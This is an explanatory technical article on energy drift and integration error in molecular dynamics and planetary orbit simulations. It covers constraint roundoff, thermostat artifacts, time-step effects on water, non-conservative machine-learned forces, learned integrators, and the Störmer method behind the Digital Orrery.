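The default tolerance for energy drift in GROMACS is 0.005 kJ/mol per nanosecond per atom, or 0.2 K per nanosecond. According to the GROMACS documentation, the actual drift is about a tenth of that, which would still add up to 20 K over a microsecond without a thermostat.

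In a test on water, the energy drift was also small with no buffer, even though the program was then missing the most forces. Errors from pairs of hydrogens raised the energy, errors from hydrogen–oxygen pairs lowered it, and the two nearly cancelled. When GROMACS sizes the buffer, it adds the absolute values of the errors from different kinds of pair so that they can't cancel.

### Vibrating bonds and rounded velocities

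The fastest chemical bonds vibrate with a period of about 10 femtoseconds, so their angular frequency ω is 0.63 per femtosecond. The Verlet method is stable only when ωh < 2, where h is the time step, so steps can be up to 3.2 femtoseconds long. A 2-femtosecond step is stable, but the computed bond vibrates 8% too fast and its energy can fall by 39% during each vibration. The usual choice of ωh = 1/2 gives a step of 0.8 femtoseconds.

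Most simulators avoid this limit by holding bond lengths constant with SHAKE or one of its successors. According to Pechlaner and colleagues, this cuts the computing time for a protein by about a factor of three. They also argue that a real bond at room temperature normally stays in its lowest quantum state, which a rigid bond describes better than a classical spring does.

Constraints also cause energy drift, because SHAKE satisfies them only within a tolerance. In the protein simulated without a cut-off, constrained bonds made the energy fall by 0.071 kJ/mol per picosecond at a 2-femtosecond step, a cooling of about 5 K per nanosecond, even though the tolerance was one part in a million. But the energy fluctuated only a fifth as much as it did with free bonds at the same step.

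Rounding can make the constraint error much worse. Lippert, Bowers and colleagues (2007), in *A common, avoidable source of error in molecular dynamics integrators*, traced one such problem to a single line of code. Most of them worked at D. E. Shaw Research, a New York company that develops molecular dynamics software. Once the constraint procedure had moved the atoms to their final positions, several popular programs recalculated each velocity as

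> v = (new position − old position) / h

Computing a velocity by subtracting successive positions is harmless in exact arithmetic but loses accuracy in single precision. A water molecule at room temperature moves roughly 0.0004 nanometres in a femtosecond. If its coordinate is about 3 nanometres, the old and new values share their first four digits, which cancel in the subtraction. The resulting velocity is accurate to about one part in 3,000, while a velocity stored directly would be accurate to one part in tens of millions.

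Lippert and colleagues illustrate the loss with a particle that starts at position 1 with velocity 1 and has a small constant acceleration. With a step of 0.001 in single precision, their formulas imply that rounding removes the effect of any acceleration below about 0.06 in the position form of the Verlet method. Leapfrog responds to accelerations a thousand times smaller, but it loses this advantage if the velocity is recalculated from positions.

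AMBER 9 and GROMACS 3.3.1 used the faulty line whenever constraints were active, and NAMD 2.6 used it by default for water. It did little damage in double precision, in which most programs ran, but GROMACS used single precision for speed. The simplest repair keeps the velocity that the program already has and adds only the change due to the constraints:

> v = (velocity before the constraints) + (corrected position − uncorrected position) / h

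Lippert and colleagues implemented this in GROMACS, and the single-precision drift fell substantially in a one-nanosecond simulation of 901 water molecules. They recommend going further and solving for the constraint forces directly, as the RATTLE algorithm does. GROMACS now gives the drift from constraints in single precision as about 0.0001 kJ/mol per nanosecond per atom, or 4 K per microsecond.

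### Splitting fast forces from slow ones

Instead of freezing the bonds, a program can calculate the bond forces, which take little computation, at every short step and the remaining forces, which take much more, only at every third or fifth step. In the impulse version of this multiple-time-step method, the slow forces act as occasional large kicks, and the bonds vibrate freely between kicks. Every piece of the motion is Hamiltonian, so the method is symplectic, but the simulation can still become unstable.

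In a simple example, a weak slow force −κq acts on a single bond of unit mass and frequency ω. The program applies this force as a kick of −Hκq once every long step H. If H is half the vibration period, the bond's position and velocity are exactly reversed at each new kick. The kick is reversed too, so it adds to the effect of the previous one. At most other intervals, the kicks come at varying points in the vibration and their effects largely cancel.

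Writing out one kick followed by one stretch of free vibration gives a two-by-two table of coefficients, as for the spring in the first section. The sum of its diagonal entries is

> 2 cos(ωH) − (κH/ω) sin(ωH)

and the motion grows exponentially whenever this sum lies outside the range from −2 to 2. This happens for H just below half a period. If κ is one hundredth of ω², the vibration grows by up to 1.6% per long step. For a 10-femtosecond bond that means a thousandfold growth in 2.2 picoseconds. The unstable range of H is only about 1% wide in this example, but a liquid contains bonds with many slightly different frequencies, and the coupling can be stronger. Area in the plane of position and momentum stays constant throughout, because a patch of starting points shrinks in one direction as fast as it stretches in the other.

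Pechlaner and colleagues saw something very similar in water with flexible bonds. They calculated the bond and angle forces every femtosecond and all other forces every 5 femtoseconds, half the vibration period of a typical fast bond. Over a 20-picosecond run, the temperature of the molecules' translation averaged 208 K, while that of their rotation and internal vibration averaged 628 K. The total energy rose about four times as fast as in the other water runs, so an energy plot would have revealed the failure.

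With a long step of 3 femtoseconds, the total energy drifted and fluctuated about as much as without splitting, so its plot would have looked normal, but the bonds and angles held 26% too little energy. For proteins, Pechlaner and colleagues concluded that constraints conserve energy better and distort other properties less than splitting does for similar computing time. Splitting saves less time than one might hope because the fastest bond vibration limits even the step used for slowly changing forces.

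### What a thermostat hides

Most molecular simulations run at constant temperature, so they need a thermostat, a procedure that adds or removes kinetic energy to keep the average temperature near a target. A common type corrects any deviation from the target at a rate equal to the deviation divided by a coupling time τ. If errors heat the system by r kelvin per picosecond, the temperature settles rτ above the target. The rigid water described earlier warmed by 1.4 K per picosecond, and at that rate it would have passed 100 °C in less than 60 picoseconds. A thermostat with τ = 0.1 picoseconds, a setting from the same study, would have kept it within about 0.14 K of the target.

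Researchers sometimes choose a shorter time step to limit energy drift. *Simulating a flexible water model as rigid* reports using a step of 2 femtoseconds for rigid water under a thermostat, but 0.5 femtoseconds for runs at constant energy, because drift made the longer step difficult to use in those runs.

Removing the heat does not necessarily repair the simulation. Errors add energy wherever they occur, while the thermostat may remove it from every atom alike, so different kinds of motion can end up at different temperatures. The best-known example involves thermostats that multiply all velocities by a common factor. If constraint errors slowly drain energy from the molecules' internal motion, the thermostat replaces it by speeding up all motion, including the drift of the whole system through space. Forces between the atoms cancel in pairs, so they cannot slow this drift, and it gains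 more energy at each rescaling. The measured temperature stays correct while the internal motion keeps getting colder.

Harvey, Tan and Cheatham described this effect in 1998 and named it the "flying ice cube" because the molecule ends up nearly frozen while flying through the simulation box. In 2018 Braun, Moosavi and Smit showed that it can happen without integration errors. Simple rescaling thermostats suppress the natural fluctuations of the kinetic energy, and this alone can transfer energy from fast vibrations to overall motion. Rescaling methods that reproduce the natural fluctuations do not have this problem.

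The usual precaution is to reset the system's overall velocity to zero at every step. According to the GROMACS documentation, a noticeable overall motion can otherwise develop in long runs and cause users to misread the temperature. At the constraint drift quoted above, the energy of this motion would take about 17 microseconds to double in rigid water, so integration errors now amplify it slowly. They amplified it faster when programs drifted more.

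### How much an energy plot can prove

Thermostats hide drift, so researchers often test a program by switching the thermostat off and plotting the total energy. A group that benchmarked OpenMM, another simulation program, argued that this test does not reliably measure accuracy.

A 5-nanosecond simulation of ubiquitin, a small protein of 1,231 atoms, used a 1-femtosecond step and no cut-off. The energy wandered up and down instead of rising steadily. In ten repeats of a 1-nanosecond run, the drift rates differed by more than their average size, so the drift in any single run was largely chance. The wandering part grew with the square root of the number of atoms, while the steady part grew faster. Drift figures from runs of different lengths or sizes are therefore hard to compare, and converting them to kelvin per nanosecond is only meaningful when the steady part dominates.

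A simulation can show little energy drift and still be inaccurate if its errors cancel. In a simulation of ubiquitin with constrained bonds, energy drifted little with a 2-femtosecond step and a strict constraint tolerance. Making the tolerance a hundred times looser caused a rapid loss of energy. Lengthening the step to 2.6 femtoseconds, which by itself would have caused rapid heating, mostly offset that loss. The drift became much smaller, although the simulation had become less accurate.

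Their more basic objection is that a symplectic integrator conserves total energy far better than it computes most of the thousands of other quantities. In their example, a charged particle's elliptical orbit gradually turned under fixed-step Verlet, like the planet's orbit in the first section. A variable-step version, which is not symplectic, kept the ellipse almost still with the same number of steps.

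The orbit is the weakest part of the group's case, and they conceded that it might not represent molecular simulations. In a liquid, chaos soon scrambles individual positions anyway, so only the averages need to be right. Checking energy is still useful, because steady drift in a run without a thermostat shows that something is wrong, although the absence of drift proves little. Lippert and colleagues used this test to show that their repair worked.

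One can also make the test stricter by varying the step and checking that the energy fluctuations follow the h² law, as they did in Toxvaerd's liquid. In the protein with free bonds and no cut-off, Pechlaner and colleagues measured fluctuations of 0.033 kJ/mol at 0.1 femtoseconds and 3.21 kJ/mol at 1 femtosecond, a factor of 97 where the theory predicts 100. In the ubiquitin example, changing the step or the tolerance separately would have revealed the cancellation. But passing this stricter test shows only that the program follows its shadow Hamiltonian, which may still differ too much from the intended one.

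### Rigid water

Water is the most important case because it surrounds almost every simulated protein. At equilibrium, each independent direction of motion has an average kinetic energy of k_BT/2, a rule called equipartition. The translation and rotation of rigid water molecules should therefore have the same temperature. Asthagiri and Beck (2023) tested this in *Equilibration between Translational and Rotational Modes in Molecular Dynamics Simulations* by simulating 2,006 molecules of a common rigid water model for ten million steps at each step size. They set the temperature to 298.15 K with a rescaling thermostat that preserves natural fluctuations.

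| Step | Translation | Rotation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 fs | 297.9 K | 298.0 K | +0.1 K |
| 1 fs | 298.3 K | 297.9 K | −0.4 K |
| 2 fs | 299.2 K | 297.1 K | −2.1 K |
| 3 fs | 300.6 K | 295.3 K | −5.3 K |

A second program gave nearly the same temperatures at 2 femtoseconds, which has been the usual time step for rigid water for decades. Runs without a thermostat showed similar differences.

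Asthagiri and Beck attribute the gap to how fast water molecules rotate. Hydrogen is so light that a small torque quickly changes a molecule's rotation, on about the same time scale as the bond vibrations that the constraints removed. Freezing the bonds therefore leaves another fast motion. Rahman and Stillinger had noticed this in 1971 and used a time step of about 0.4 femtoseconds.

The shadow Hamiltonian suggests why the gap has the size it does. For a spring of frequency ω and mass m, the correction from the first section makes it

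> (1 + ω²h²/6) p²/2m + (1 − ω²h²/12) mω²q²/2

If this altered energy is spread equally among the motions, the kinetic energy calculated from velocity Verlet's p is too low by a fraction ω²h²/6, so fast motions appear colder than slow ones. For a rocking motion with a period of 60 femtoseconds, roughly that of a molecule in liquid water, a 2-femtosecond step should make the temperature appear 2.2 K too low. This estimate is rough, since a rotating molecule is not a spring, but it is close to the measured gap, which also grows roughly as h².

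Leapfrog should show the opposite, because its half-step velocities make the same spring look too hot by a fraction ω²h²/12. Pechlaner and colleagues, who used leapfrog, measured a higher temperature for rotation (317 K) than for translation (305 K) in rigid water with a 5-femtosecond time step. Part of the gap therefore probably depends on which velocities the program uses to calculate temperature. Asthagiri and Beck acknowledge an earlier argument that velocity Verlet's velocities are not the best for measuring temperature.

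An inaccurate temperature measurement can still disrupt a simulation, because the thermostat acts on it. Finkelstein, Cheng and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Challenge of Stochastic Størmer-Verlet Thermostats Generating Correct Statistics* that finite time steps distort the relation between position and velocity. If a thermostat sets the kinetic temperature exactly right, the atoms' positions end up with the wrong distribution. In the table, the thermostat holds the average of the translational and rotational temperatures near its target, so translation becomes too hot when rotation appears too cold.

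Properties that do not involve velocities also change. Asthagiri and Beck calculated the entropy change when a small cavity opens in the water, a standard quantity in theories of how oil and water separate. The entropy change was −12.8 calories per mole per kelvin with a 0.5-femtosecond step and −18.6 with a 2-femtosecond step. The cavity's free energy at room temperature was about the same with both steps, so a researcher who checked only the free energy would have missed the difference in entropy.

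Asthagiri, Valiya Parambathu and Beck (2025), in *Consequences of the failure of equipartition for the p–V behavior*, extended the test to constant pressure. Lengthening the time step from 0.5 to 2 femtoseconds increased the volume per water molecule by about 0.02 cubic ångströms, or 0.07%. In a box of 10,000 molecules, the increase is 200 cubic ångströms, which is larger than the 116 cubic ångström change in one protein's volume when it folds. They also held a small protein called BBA in a fixed shape and calculated part of the free energy of its interaction with water. The same change in time step shifted the result by more than BBA's entire folding free energy, about 0.7 kcal/mol.

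These comparisons probably overstate the danger for protein folding. A folding free energy is the difference in free energy between the folded and unfolded protein in the same water, so much of the error may cancel. Asthagiri and colleagues calculated the shift for only one shape, and their test of how the time step affects the size of a freely moving protein was inconclusive. Their results are stronger evidence about water itself, because volumes from different thermostats and pressure controls agreed only at the shortest time step.

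People often lengthen the time step by moving mass from heavy atoms to the hydrogens bonded to them, which slows the fastest motions. Asthagiri and colleagues found that this helped somewhat in water and was defensible up to 2 femtoseconds, but it did not correct the volume at 4 femtoseconds, the step for which people usually adopt it.

Follow-up work has found the same sensitivity in other properties. *Equipartition and the temperature of maximum density of TIP4/2005 water* (2025) reports that longer steps lower the temperature at which another water model is densest, and that different programs agree well once the step is short enough for equipartition. *Rotational Memory Function of SPC/E water* (2026) repeated the temperature test and again puts the step limit at 0.5 femtoseconds. *Large integration time-step in molecular dynamics simulation* (2026) reports that long steps artificially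 strengthen the attraction between oily molecules in water, an attraction that helps hold proteins together. It attributes this to the excess translational temperature, which has the same effect as warming the water.

Some studies can accept less accuracy. Rosas Jiménez, Fábián and Hummer (2024), in *Faster Sampling in Molecular Dynamics Simulations with TIP3P-F Water*, reduced the mass of water to about a sixteenth and moved some of the remaining mass from oxygen to hydrogen. At a 2-femtosecond step, this is equivalent to simulating full-mass water with the same redistribution at 8 femtoseconds. The average energy and volume did not change substantially, and proteins explored their shapes up to about twice as fast. *Surface phase transitions and crystal habits of ice in the atmosphere* describes a similar tradeoff for very large simulations of ice. The researchers chose a 3-femtosecond step,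 checked that energy was well conserved, and accepted that the shadow Hamiltonian might shift their transition temperatures by 1 or 2 K. That shift is acceptable when the features of interest are many degrees apart, but not when a study depends on a difference of 1 K.

Asthagiri and colleagues recommend calculating the mean energy or volume at several step sizes before starting a large project. This takes extra runs, but it tests quantities that people want to know, and it can be done with the thermostat on.

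## What happened when machine-learned forces entered molecular dynamics?

In the 2020s, some simulated water heated up by thousands of kelvin per nanosecond, even though the programs used the Verlet method. Neural networks now computed the forces, and some of these networks produced non-conservative forces.

Neural networks offered a way around the old trade-off between speed and accuracy. Simple formulas such as the Lennard-Jones potential are fast but inaccurate, while quantum-mechanical calculations are accurate but far too slow to repeat for millions of steps. Researchers therefore run the quantum calculation on thousands or millions of arrangements of atoms and train a network to reproduce the results. The network then supplies the forces, and an ordinary integrator uses them to update the atoms' positions and velocities.

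### Energy first, or forces directly

In the more common design, the network takes the atoms' positions and outputs a single number, the potential energy. The program then differentiates the energy with respect to every coordinate by working backwards through the network. The resulting forces are conservative even if the network has learned the energy badly, provided the predicted energy is a smooth function of the positions.

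The other design skips the backward pass and outputs three force components for each atom. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) reports that obtaining forces by differentiating an energy takes two to three times as much computation as predicting them directly. But directly predicted forces are not guaranteed to be the gradient of any energy unless the designer adds a constraint that enforces this.

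The simplest force of this kind acts on a particle in a plane as F = c(−y, x). It points at right angles to the line from the centre and has strength cr at distance r. A particle that goes once round a circle of radius r has this force behind it for the whole distance of 2πr, so the force does work

> cr × 2πr = 2πcr²

The particle is then back where it started, with that much more energy. No potential energy could account for the gain, because it would need two values at the same point. The exact motion under this force doesn't conserve energy, so no integrator can. A shorter time step only reproduces the gain more accurately.

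Now suppose the particle has unit mass and a spring holds it in its orbit with angular frequency 1. The orbit's energy is r², so each turn raises it by a fraction 2πc. With c = 0.001, the extra force is a thousandth of the spring's pull, but by time 10,000, after about 1,600 turns, the energy has grown roughly 22,000-fold. A particle circling the other way loses energy at the same rate. Swinging back and forth in a straight line is an equal mix of the two circular motions, so a particle moving this way ends up gaining energy, because the growing motion soon outweighs the shrinking one. This may partly explain why non-conservative forces usually heat a simulation.

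An error of the same size but of the form −c(x, y) does almost no harm. It makes the spring 0.1% stiffer, and the Verlet method handles the stiffer spring as well as the original one. Learned forces are usually scored by their average error on test arrangements, and that score is the same for the two kinds of error.

*Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) describes a test for a related problem, forces that don't match the model's own energy. It compares two artificial models of a two-atom molecule that have identical forces but different energies. The model whose forces match its energy scores 1.00 on a consistency scale where 1 is perfect. The other scores 0.43, even though its energy is more accurate. Both models would produce the same motion, so a low score is a warning sign for heating but doesn't measure it.

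### Accurate forces, unstable simulations

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Forces are not Enough*, had already shown that the force error poorly predicts how a simulation will behave. They tested nine networks on small molecules, water, a short peptide and a solid battery material. The table gives some of their results for 64 water molecules under a thermostat, with a 1-femtosecond time step. Forces are in thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström, and a run counts as failed once the spacing of the atoms becomes clearly unrealistic.

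| Network | Forces | Average force error (meV/Å) | Average time before failure, out of 500 ps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GemNet-T | from an energy | 0.7 | 25 ps |
| GemNet-dT | direct | 1.3 | 7 ps |
| DimeNet | from an energy | 1.4 | 30 ps |
| NequIP | from an energy | 1.5 | no failure |
| DeepPot-SE | from an energy | 5.8 | 247 ps |
| SphereNet | from an energy | 16.1 | no failure |

The water simulation that used the network with the smallest force error failed after 25 picoseconds, while the one that used SphereNet, which had the largest force error, ran to the end. But the error in SphereNet's diffusion rate was almost as large as the true rate.

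Non-conservative forces can't explain most of these failures, because five of the six networks compute forces by differentiating an energy. In the collapses that Fu and colleagues examined, a small local error led to an arrangement of atoms unlike any in the training data, the network returned enormous forces, and the simulation collapsed soon afterwards. Neither shorter time steps nor nine times as much training data made GemNet-T more stable. A symplectic integrator can keep the total energy constant while the atoms move into a low-energy region that exists on the learned energy surface but not on the real one.

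The two versions of GemNet offer the closest comparison of the designs. For the peptide, GemNet-T completed all six runs of 5 nanoseconds, while GemNet-dT, the direct version, completed none. Fu and colleagues attribute this difference to energy conservation. However, GemNet-dT lasted longer on all four small molecules. In the battery material, it was just as stable under a thermostat, gave a similar diffusion rate and ran 2.6 times faster, though its energy drifted without the thermostat. The two versions also differ in architecture, so these results don't isolate the effect of energy conservation.

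### Heating by 7 K per picosecond

Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024) made a cleaner comparison in *The dark side of the forces*. They trained one type of network, PET, in both the direct and conservative designs on the same quantum calculations of water. The direct version's force errors were about 30% higher. Without a thermostat, the conservative version's temperature fluctuated around its starting value, while the direct version heated up by about 7 K per picosecond, fast enough to bring room-temperature water to its boiling point in about 10 picoseconds. This heating was five times as fast as that of the rigid water with the crude molecular cut-off in the previous section.

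With ORB, a general-purpose direct model not trained on this water data, the simulation heated about ten times faster still. Simulations of graphene, amorphous carbon and aluminium also gained energy with ORB and another direct model, Equiformer, but stayed stable with two general-purpose models that compute forces by differentiating an energy.

Bigi and colleagues measure how far a force is from conservative by calculating how each force component changes with each coordinate. For a conservative force, the resulting table is symmetric because its entries are second derivatives of an energy. The size of the antisymmetric part, as a fraction of the whole, is a number λ between 0 and 1. λ is almost exactly c, or 0.001, in the example of the spring with a circulating force. They found 0.004 for direct PET, 0.015 for ORB and 0.017 for Equiformer. Atoms in a liquid don't keep circling in the same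 direction, so most of the work cancels and the liquid heats much more slowly than the spring example would suggest. λ also grew with the distance between atoms, and almost none of the force's variation was conservative for atoms much more than about 6 ångströms apart. This matters most for slow, collective motions.

They also moved one water molecule around a closed path and added up the work. Direct PET did 132 meV of net work, about five times the thermal energy k_BT at room temperature. ORB did only 15 meV, even though it heated the liquid ten times faster than PET did, so the result from a single loop can be misleading. *Specialized machine learning force fields for materials dynamics* (2026) recommends checking both closed-loop work and energy drift for direct forces.

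Thermostats controlled the average temperature, but strong coupling slowed diffusion. For direct PET, the rule from the previous section, heating rate times coupling time, predicts a temperature excess of 7 K at a coupling time of 1 picosecond and 0.7 K at 0.1 picoseconds, but the measured values were 12.8 K and 1.4 K. A coupling time of 0.01 picoseconds removed nearly all of the excess, but this thermostat acts on each atom separately, and at that strength it slowed diffusion about fivefold. Simulations then need to run longer to sample the same range of arrangements, which cancels the speed advantage of direct forces.

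A thermostat that rescales all velocities together barely disturbs diffusion, but it left hydrogen and oxygen at different temperatures. With a target of 300 K, hydrogen averaged 296 K and oxygen 310 K using direct PET, compared with 336 K and 230 K using ORB. The overall temperature with ORB was still within about 1 K of the target. Rescaling the velocities at every step to keep the total energy constant had a similar effect.

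### The case for direct forces

Direct-force models have remained popular because they take less computing time. On 192 atoms, the conservative version of PET took 19.4 milliseconds per step and the direct version took 8.6. The direct version also trained nearly three times faster, so a fixed computing budget allows more passes through a large data set. On some benchmarks direct models have lower errors, perhaps because they can fit forces and energies separately. But not all direct models are fast, and Equiformer took 1,580 milliseconds per step.

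Another argument is that a large enough network might learn conservation from data. Bigi and colleagues expect direct models to come closer to conserving energy as they become more accurate, because the forces they are trained to reproduce are conservative. Networks can learn to treat rotated copies of a molecule alike from randomly rotated training examples, but they can't learn conservation from transformed copies, because conservation relates the force on one atom to the position of another. Penalizing the antisymmetric part directly during training would be impractical because it would take up to three extra calculations per atom for every example.

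In some systems, predicting forces directly is the right choice in principle. *Machine learning nonequilibrium phase transitions in charge-density wave insulators* (2026) studies materials driven far from equilibrium, where the true forces on the atoms generally cannot be derived from a potential energy.

For ordinary simulations, the most convincing proposal is to use both designs. The program moves the atoms with cheap direct forces and, every eighth step, applies a correction equal to the accumulated difference from the conservative forces. This is the multiple-time-step method of the previous section, with the split between an approximate force and its error instead of between fast and slow forces. If a conservative evaluation costs F times as much as a direct one and the correction comes every M steps, the average cost per step is

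> 1 + (F − 1)/M

times that of direct forces alone. PET's measured F of 2.7 gives 1.21 for M = 8, which agrees with the reported slowdown of about 20%. In the water tests the results were almost indistinguishable from fully conservative ones. The combined step is not exactly symplectic, because one of its pieces is not Hamiltonian, so the case for it rests on such tests. A version published in 2026, *Faster Molecular Dynamics with Neural Network Potentials via Distilled Multiple Time-Stepping*, needed extra measures for stability, including heavier hydrogens and a procedure that rewinds the simulation when the two models disagree.

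Training can also combine the designs. Bigi and colleagues first trained a network on direct forces, then fine-tuned its energy output so that the gradient gave accurate forces. Fine-tuning took one day on one processor, whereas training from scratch had taken two days on four processors, and the final force error was about the same.

Most current models, including the widely used MACE and NequIP, still compute forces by differentiating an energy. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) gives this as the general rule, but adds that several recent leading models use directly predicted forces in training, simulation or both. PET-MAD, a general-purpose version of PET, offers both kinds of force.

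### Learning the whole step

Some researchers have replaced the integrator as well. *FlashMD* (Bigi, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2025) trained networks on short Verlet trajectories with a step of 0.25 femtoseconds to predict all positions and momenta up to 64 femtoseconds ahead. One prediction can thus replace dozens or hundreds of force evaluations.

FlashMD conserves total momentum by construction, but not energy. In a constant-energy test on water with 4-femtosecond jumps, the energy drifted badly until the program began rescaling the momenta after each jump. Rescaling corrects only the total energy, not how it is divided among the atoms. In thermostatted water with a target of 450 K, the general-purpose network with 1-femtosecond jumps gave the right overall temperature, but oxygen was 59 K too cold and hydrogen 28 K too hot. A network trained only on water did better even with 16-femtosecond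 jumps, with oxygen 11 K too cold and hydrogen 5 K too hot. Long jumps are therefore not the only source of the imbalance, which resembles the one that direct forces produce. However, the violation of symplecticity did grow rapidly with jump length.

Even so, FlashMD reproduced the spacing of atoms in water and found the temperature at which a lithium electrolyte becomes highly conductive. It was 50 times faster than conventional simulation for water and 3.4 times faster for the electrolyte. The speedup for water would be about half as large against a Verlet run with 0.5-femtosecond steps, which is also stable.

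*Learning Hamiltonian Flow Maps* (Ripken, Plainer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train on unconnected snapshots instead of example trajectories, by requiring the predicted average motion over different time spans to be consistent. It reports stable time steps far beyond the limit of classical integrators.

A learned step can also be symplectic by design. Bigi, Spies and Ceriotti (2025), in *Learning the action for long-time-step simulations of molecular dynamics*, train a network to output a single number S, from which the program calculates the changes in momentum and position:

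> Δp = −∂S/∂q̄, and Δq = ∂S/∂p̄

Here q̄ and p̄ are the averages of the old and new values. If a smooth S gives a well-defined step, that step is symplectic, much as any smooth energy gives a conservative force. For the unit spring, S = tan(h/2)(p̄² + q̄²) reproduces the exact motion, with no phase error, unlike Verlet. But this S becomes infinite when h reaches half the spring's period, which is 5 femtoseconds for a fast chemical bond. Long steps may therefore be hard to learn for molecules with such bonds.

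In liquid argon with a step of 16 femtoseconds, a network that directly predicted the new state rapidly heated the liquid, while the symplectic network conserved energy very well. That step is not much longer than the 10 femtoseconds Verlet used in 1967. Flexible water was a harder test. With a step of 2 femtoseconds, the direct network's energy drifted and its hydrogen and oxygen temperatures separated, but the symplectic correction progressively removed both errors. In germanium telluride, a material used in computer memory, the step was 30 femtoseconds, compared with 4 for the Verlet integrator. The direct network's error was small, a temperature difference of less than 20 K between the two elements, and the correction eliminated it.

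The correction takes a lot of computation because q̄ and p̄ depend on the new state, which has not been computed yet. The program has to start from a guess, usually the direct network's prediction, and improve it repeatedly, with a backward pass through the network each time. Germanium telluride needed 16 rounds to bring the two elements to the same temperature. If the program stops early to save time, the step is only approximately symplectic. For solid aluminium, the symplectic network was still about six times faster than Verlet with a learned potential, and the average volume agreed to within 0.1%. For water and argon, it saved no time over the traditional force formulas, which take much less computation than a neural network.

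## How were planetary orbits integrated before 1991, and how large was the drift?

Astronomers were carefully measuring energy drift years before they changed integrators. Even a tiny drift eventually puts a planet in the wrong place. Errors in position matter more for planets than for the atoms of a liquid, because whether two planets ever meet depends on where each one is along its orbit.

Researchers ran long simulations to find out whether the solar system is stable. In 1961 Vladimir Arnold showed that many possible planetary systems are stable if the planets' masses are small enough and their orbits are close enough to circles in a single plane. The real planets don't meet his conditions. Pluto was especially worrying because its orbit crosses Neptune's. In 1965 Cohen and Hubbard simulated the two orbits over 120,000 years and found that Pluto goes round the Sun twice for every three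 orbits of Neptune, a pattern that keeps them apart. Nobody knew whether the pattern would last for billions of years. Numerical errors could also break it in a simulation. Grazier, Newman and colleagues (2004) warn in *Long simulations of the Solar System* that if the computed positions are too far off, Neptune will eventually scatter Pluto or collide with it.

### From an energy error to a wrong position

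The energy of a planet's orbit determines the orbit's size, and by Kepler's third law the size determines the period. If a is the average radius, the energy is proportional to −1/a and the angular speed n to a^(−3/2). A small relative error δ in the energy therefore causes a relative error of 3δ/2 in the angular speed. If the energy drifts at a steady relative rate s, then δ = st, and the error in longitude (the planet's angle along its orbit) builds up to

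> Δλ = (3/4) n s t²

In *Multistep Methods for Integrating the Solar System*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Skordos (1988) compares this to two cars on elliptical racing tracks. If one track is slightly larger, the car on it falls behind by the same distance every lap. If that track also keeps growing, the car falls behind by more each lap, and the gap grows as the square of time.

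Gerald Sussman, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleague Jack Wisdom, a planetary scientist, took part in the longest simulations of 1986. The relative energy drift in these simulations was 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ a year, which adds up to less than two parts in a hundred million over 100 million years. But Jupiter completes 8.4 million orbits in that time, and with n = 0.53 radians a year, the formula puts it 41 degrees from its true position. *Numerical Evidence that the Motion of Pluto is Chaotic* (Sussman and Wisdom, 1988) gives an error of about 50 degrees in Jupiter's longitude, while Grazier and colleagues quote 100.

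### The Störmer multistep method

The 1986 simulations used a high-order version of the method named after Carl Störmer, and so did several other long integrations of the time. It starts from the position form of the Verlet method but replaces the single acceleration by a weighted sum of many:

> xₙ₊₁ = 2xₙ − xₙ₋₁ + h² (b₀aₙ + b₁aₙ₋₁ + … + b₁₂aₙ₋₁₂)

The weights come from fitting a polynomial through the stored accelerations and integrating it twice. With one acceleration, this gives the Verlet method. With three, the weights are 13/12, −1/6 and 1/12. Sussman and Wisdom call the version with thirteen accelerations 12th-order, while others call it 13th-order, probably because they define order by the error in position rather than the degree of the polynomial.

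Raising the method's order adds little computation, since each step needs only one new force evaluation however many past accelerations it uses. The method also suits planets better than liquids, because planets move smoothly on nearly circular orbits, so a polynomial through thirteen past accelerations predicts the next stretch of motion very well.

However, Skordos found that the version with one more acceleration becomes unstable for Jupiter at steps longer than about 40 days, or 108 steps per orbit. The Verlet method needs only a little over three steps per oscillation to stay stable on a spring. Skordos searched for higher-order methods of the same type that would remain stable at 40-day steps and found only one, whose coefficients needed more digits than ordinary double precision provides.

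Störmer's formula drifts because the accelerations it adds to the Verlet method all come from earlier steps, which destroys that method's time-reversibility. With three accelerations, it acts like weak friction on the unit spring of the first section and drains energy at a rate of about h³/12. At h = 0.1, more than half the energy is gone by time 10,000. With thirteen accelerations, the leading term of this kind shrinks as h¹³, so it can be extremely small but is never zero.

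Kinoshita and Nakai, in *New Methods for Long-Time Numerical Integration of Planetary Orbits*, demonstrated the drift on the five outer planets, from Jupiter to Pluto. They integrated the orbits over 500,000 years with a 50-day step, using quadruple precision (over thirty digits) to keep roundoff error from affecting the results. Energy and angular momentum both drifted in proportion to time.

### Roundoff and Brouwer's law

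In 1937 the astronomer Dirk Brouwer worked out how roundoff error should grow if the rounding is random, a result now known as Brouwer's law. Rounding then changes the energy at each step by a small amount that is equally likely to be positive or negative, so after N steps the typical total is √N times the change in one step. The energy error therefore grows as the square root of time and, by the same argument as before, the longitude error grows as t^(3/2).

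If each step in a run of 9.4 billion changes the energy by one part in 10¹⁶, the final error is about one part in a million when the changes all have the same sign, and about one part in a hundred billion when their signs are random. The random case, Brouwer's law, is the best an integrator can do at a given precision. It reaches that limit only if its truncation error is negligible and its rounding is unbiased.

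Skordos tested both growth laws on a planet orbiting the Sun alone, where the exact answer is known. Truncation error in position grew as t² and roundoff as t^(3/2), so even a small truncation error eventually overtakes roundoff. In one test with Jupiter's orbit and extra precision, the error came only from roundoff at first, but by 262,144 orbits, or about three million years, it was growing as t².

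### The Digital Orrery

In the early 1980s, a university department's general-purpose computer took about an hour to follow the outer planets for 40,000 years. At that rate, a run of 845 million years would have taken 2.4 years. Applegate, Douglas, Sussman and colleagues built a special computer for the job, which they describe in *A Digital Orrery* (1985). It occupied about a cubic foot, drew 150 watts and had ten identical boards connected in a ring, normally one for each body. The positions travelled round the ring, and each board added the pull of each body as its position arrived. The machine did the 40,000-year calculation in 100 seconds.

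At a 40-day step, the acceleration term in Störmer's formula moves Jupiter by only about 0.3% of its distance from the Sun, so adding this term to the position loses the term's last two or three digits to roundoff. The Orrery's chips did not support higher precision, so the program had to emulate it with extra operations for a few critical additions, which took about 20% of the running time. In a section on their mistakes, Applegate and colleagues admit that some forethought would have revealed the problem.

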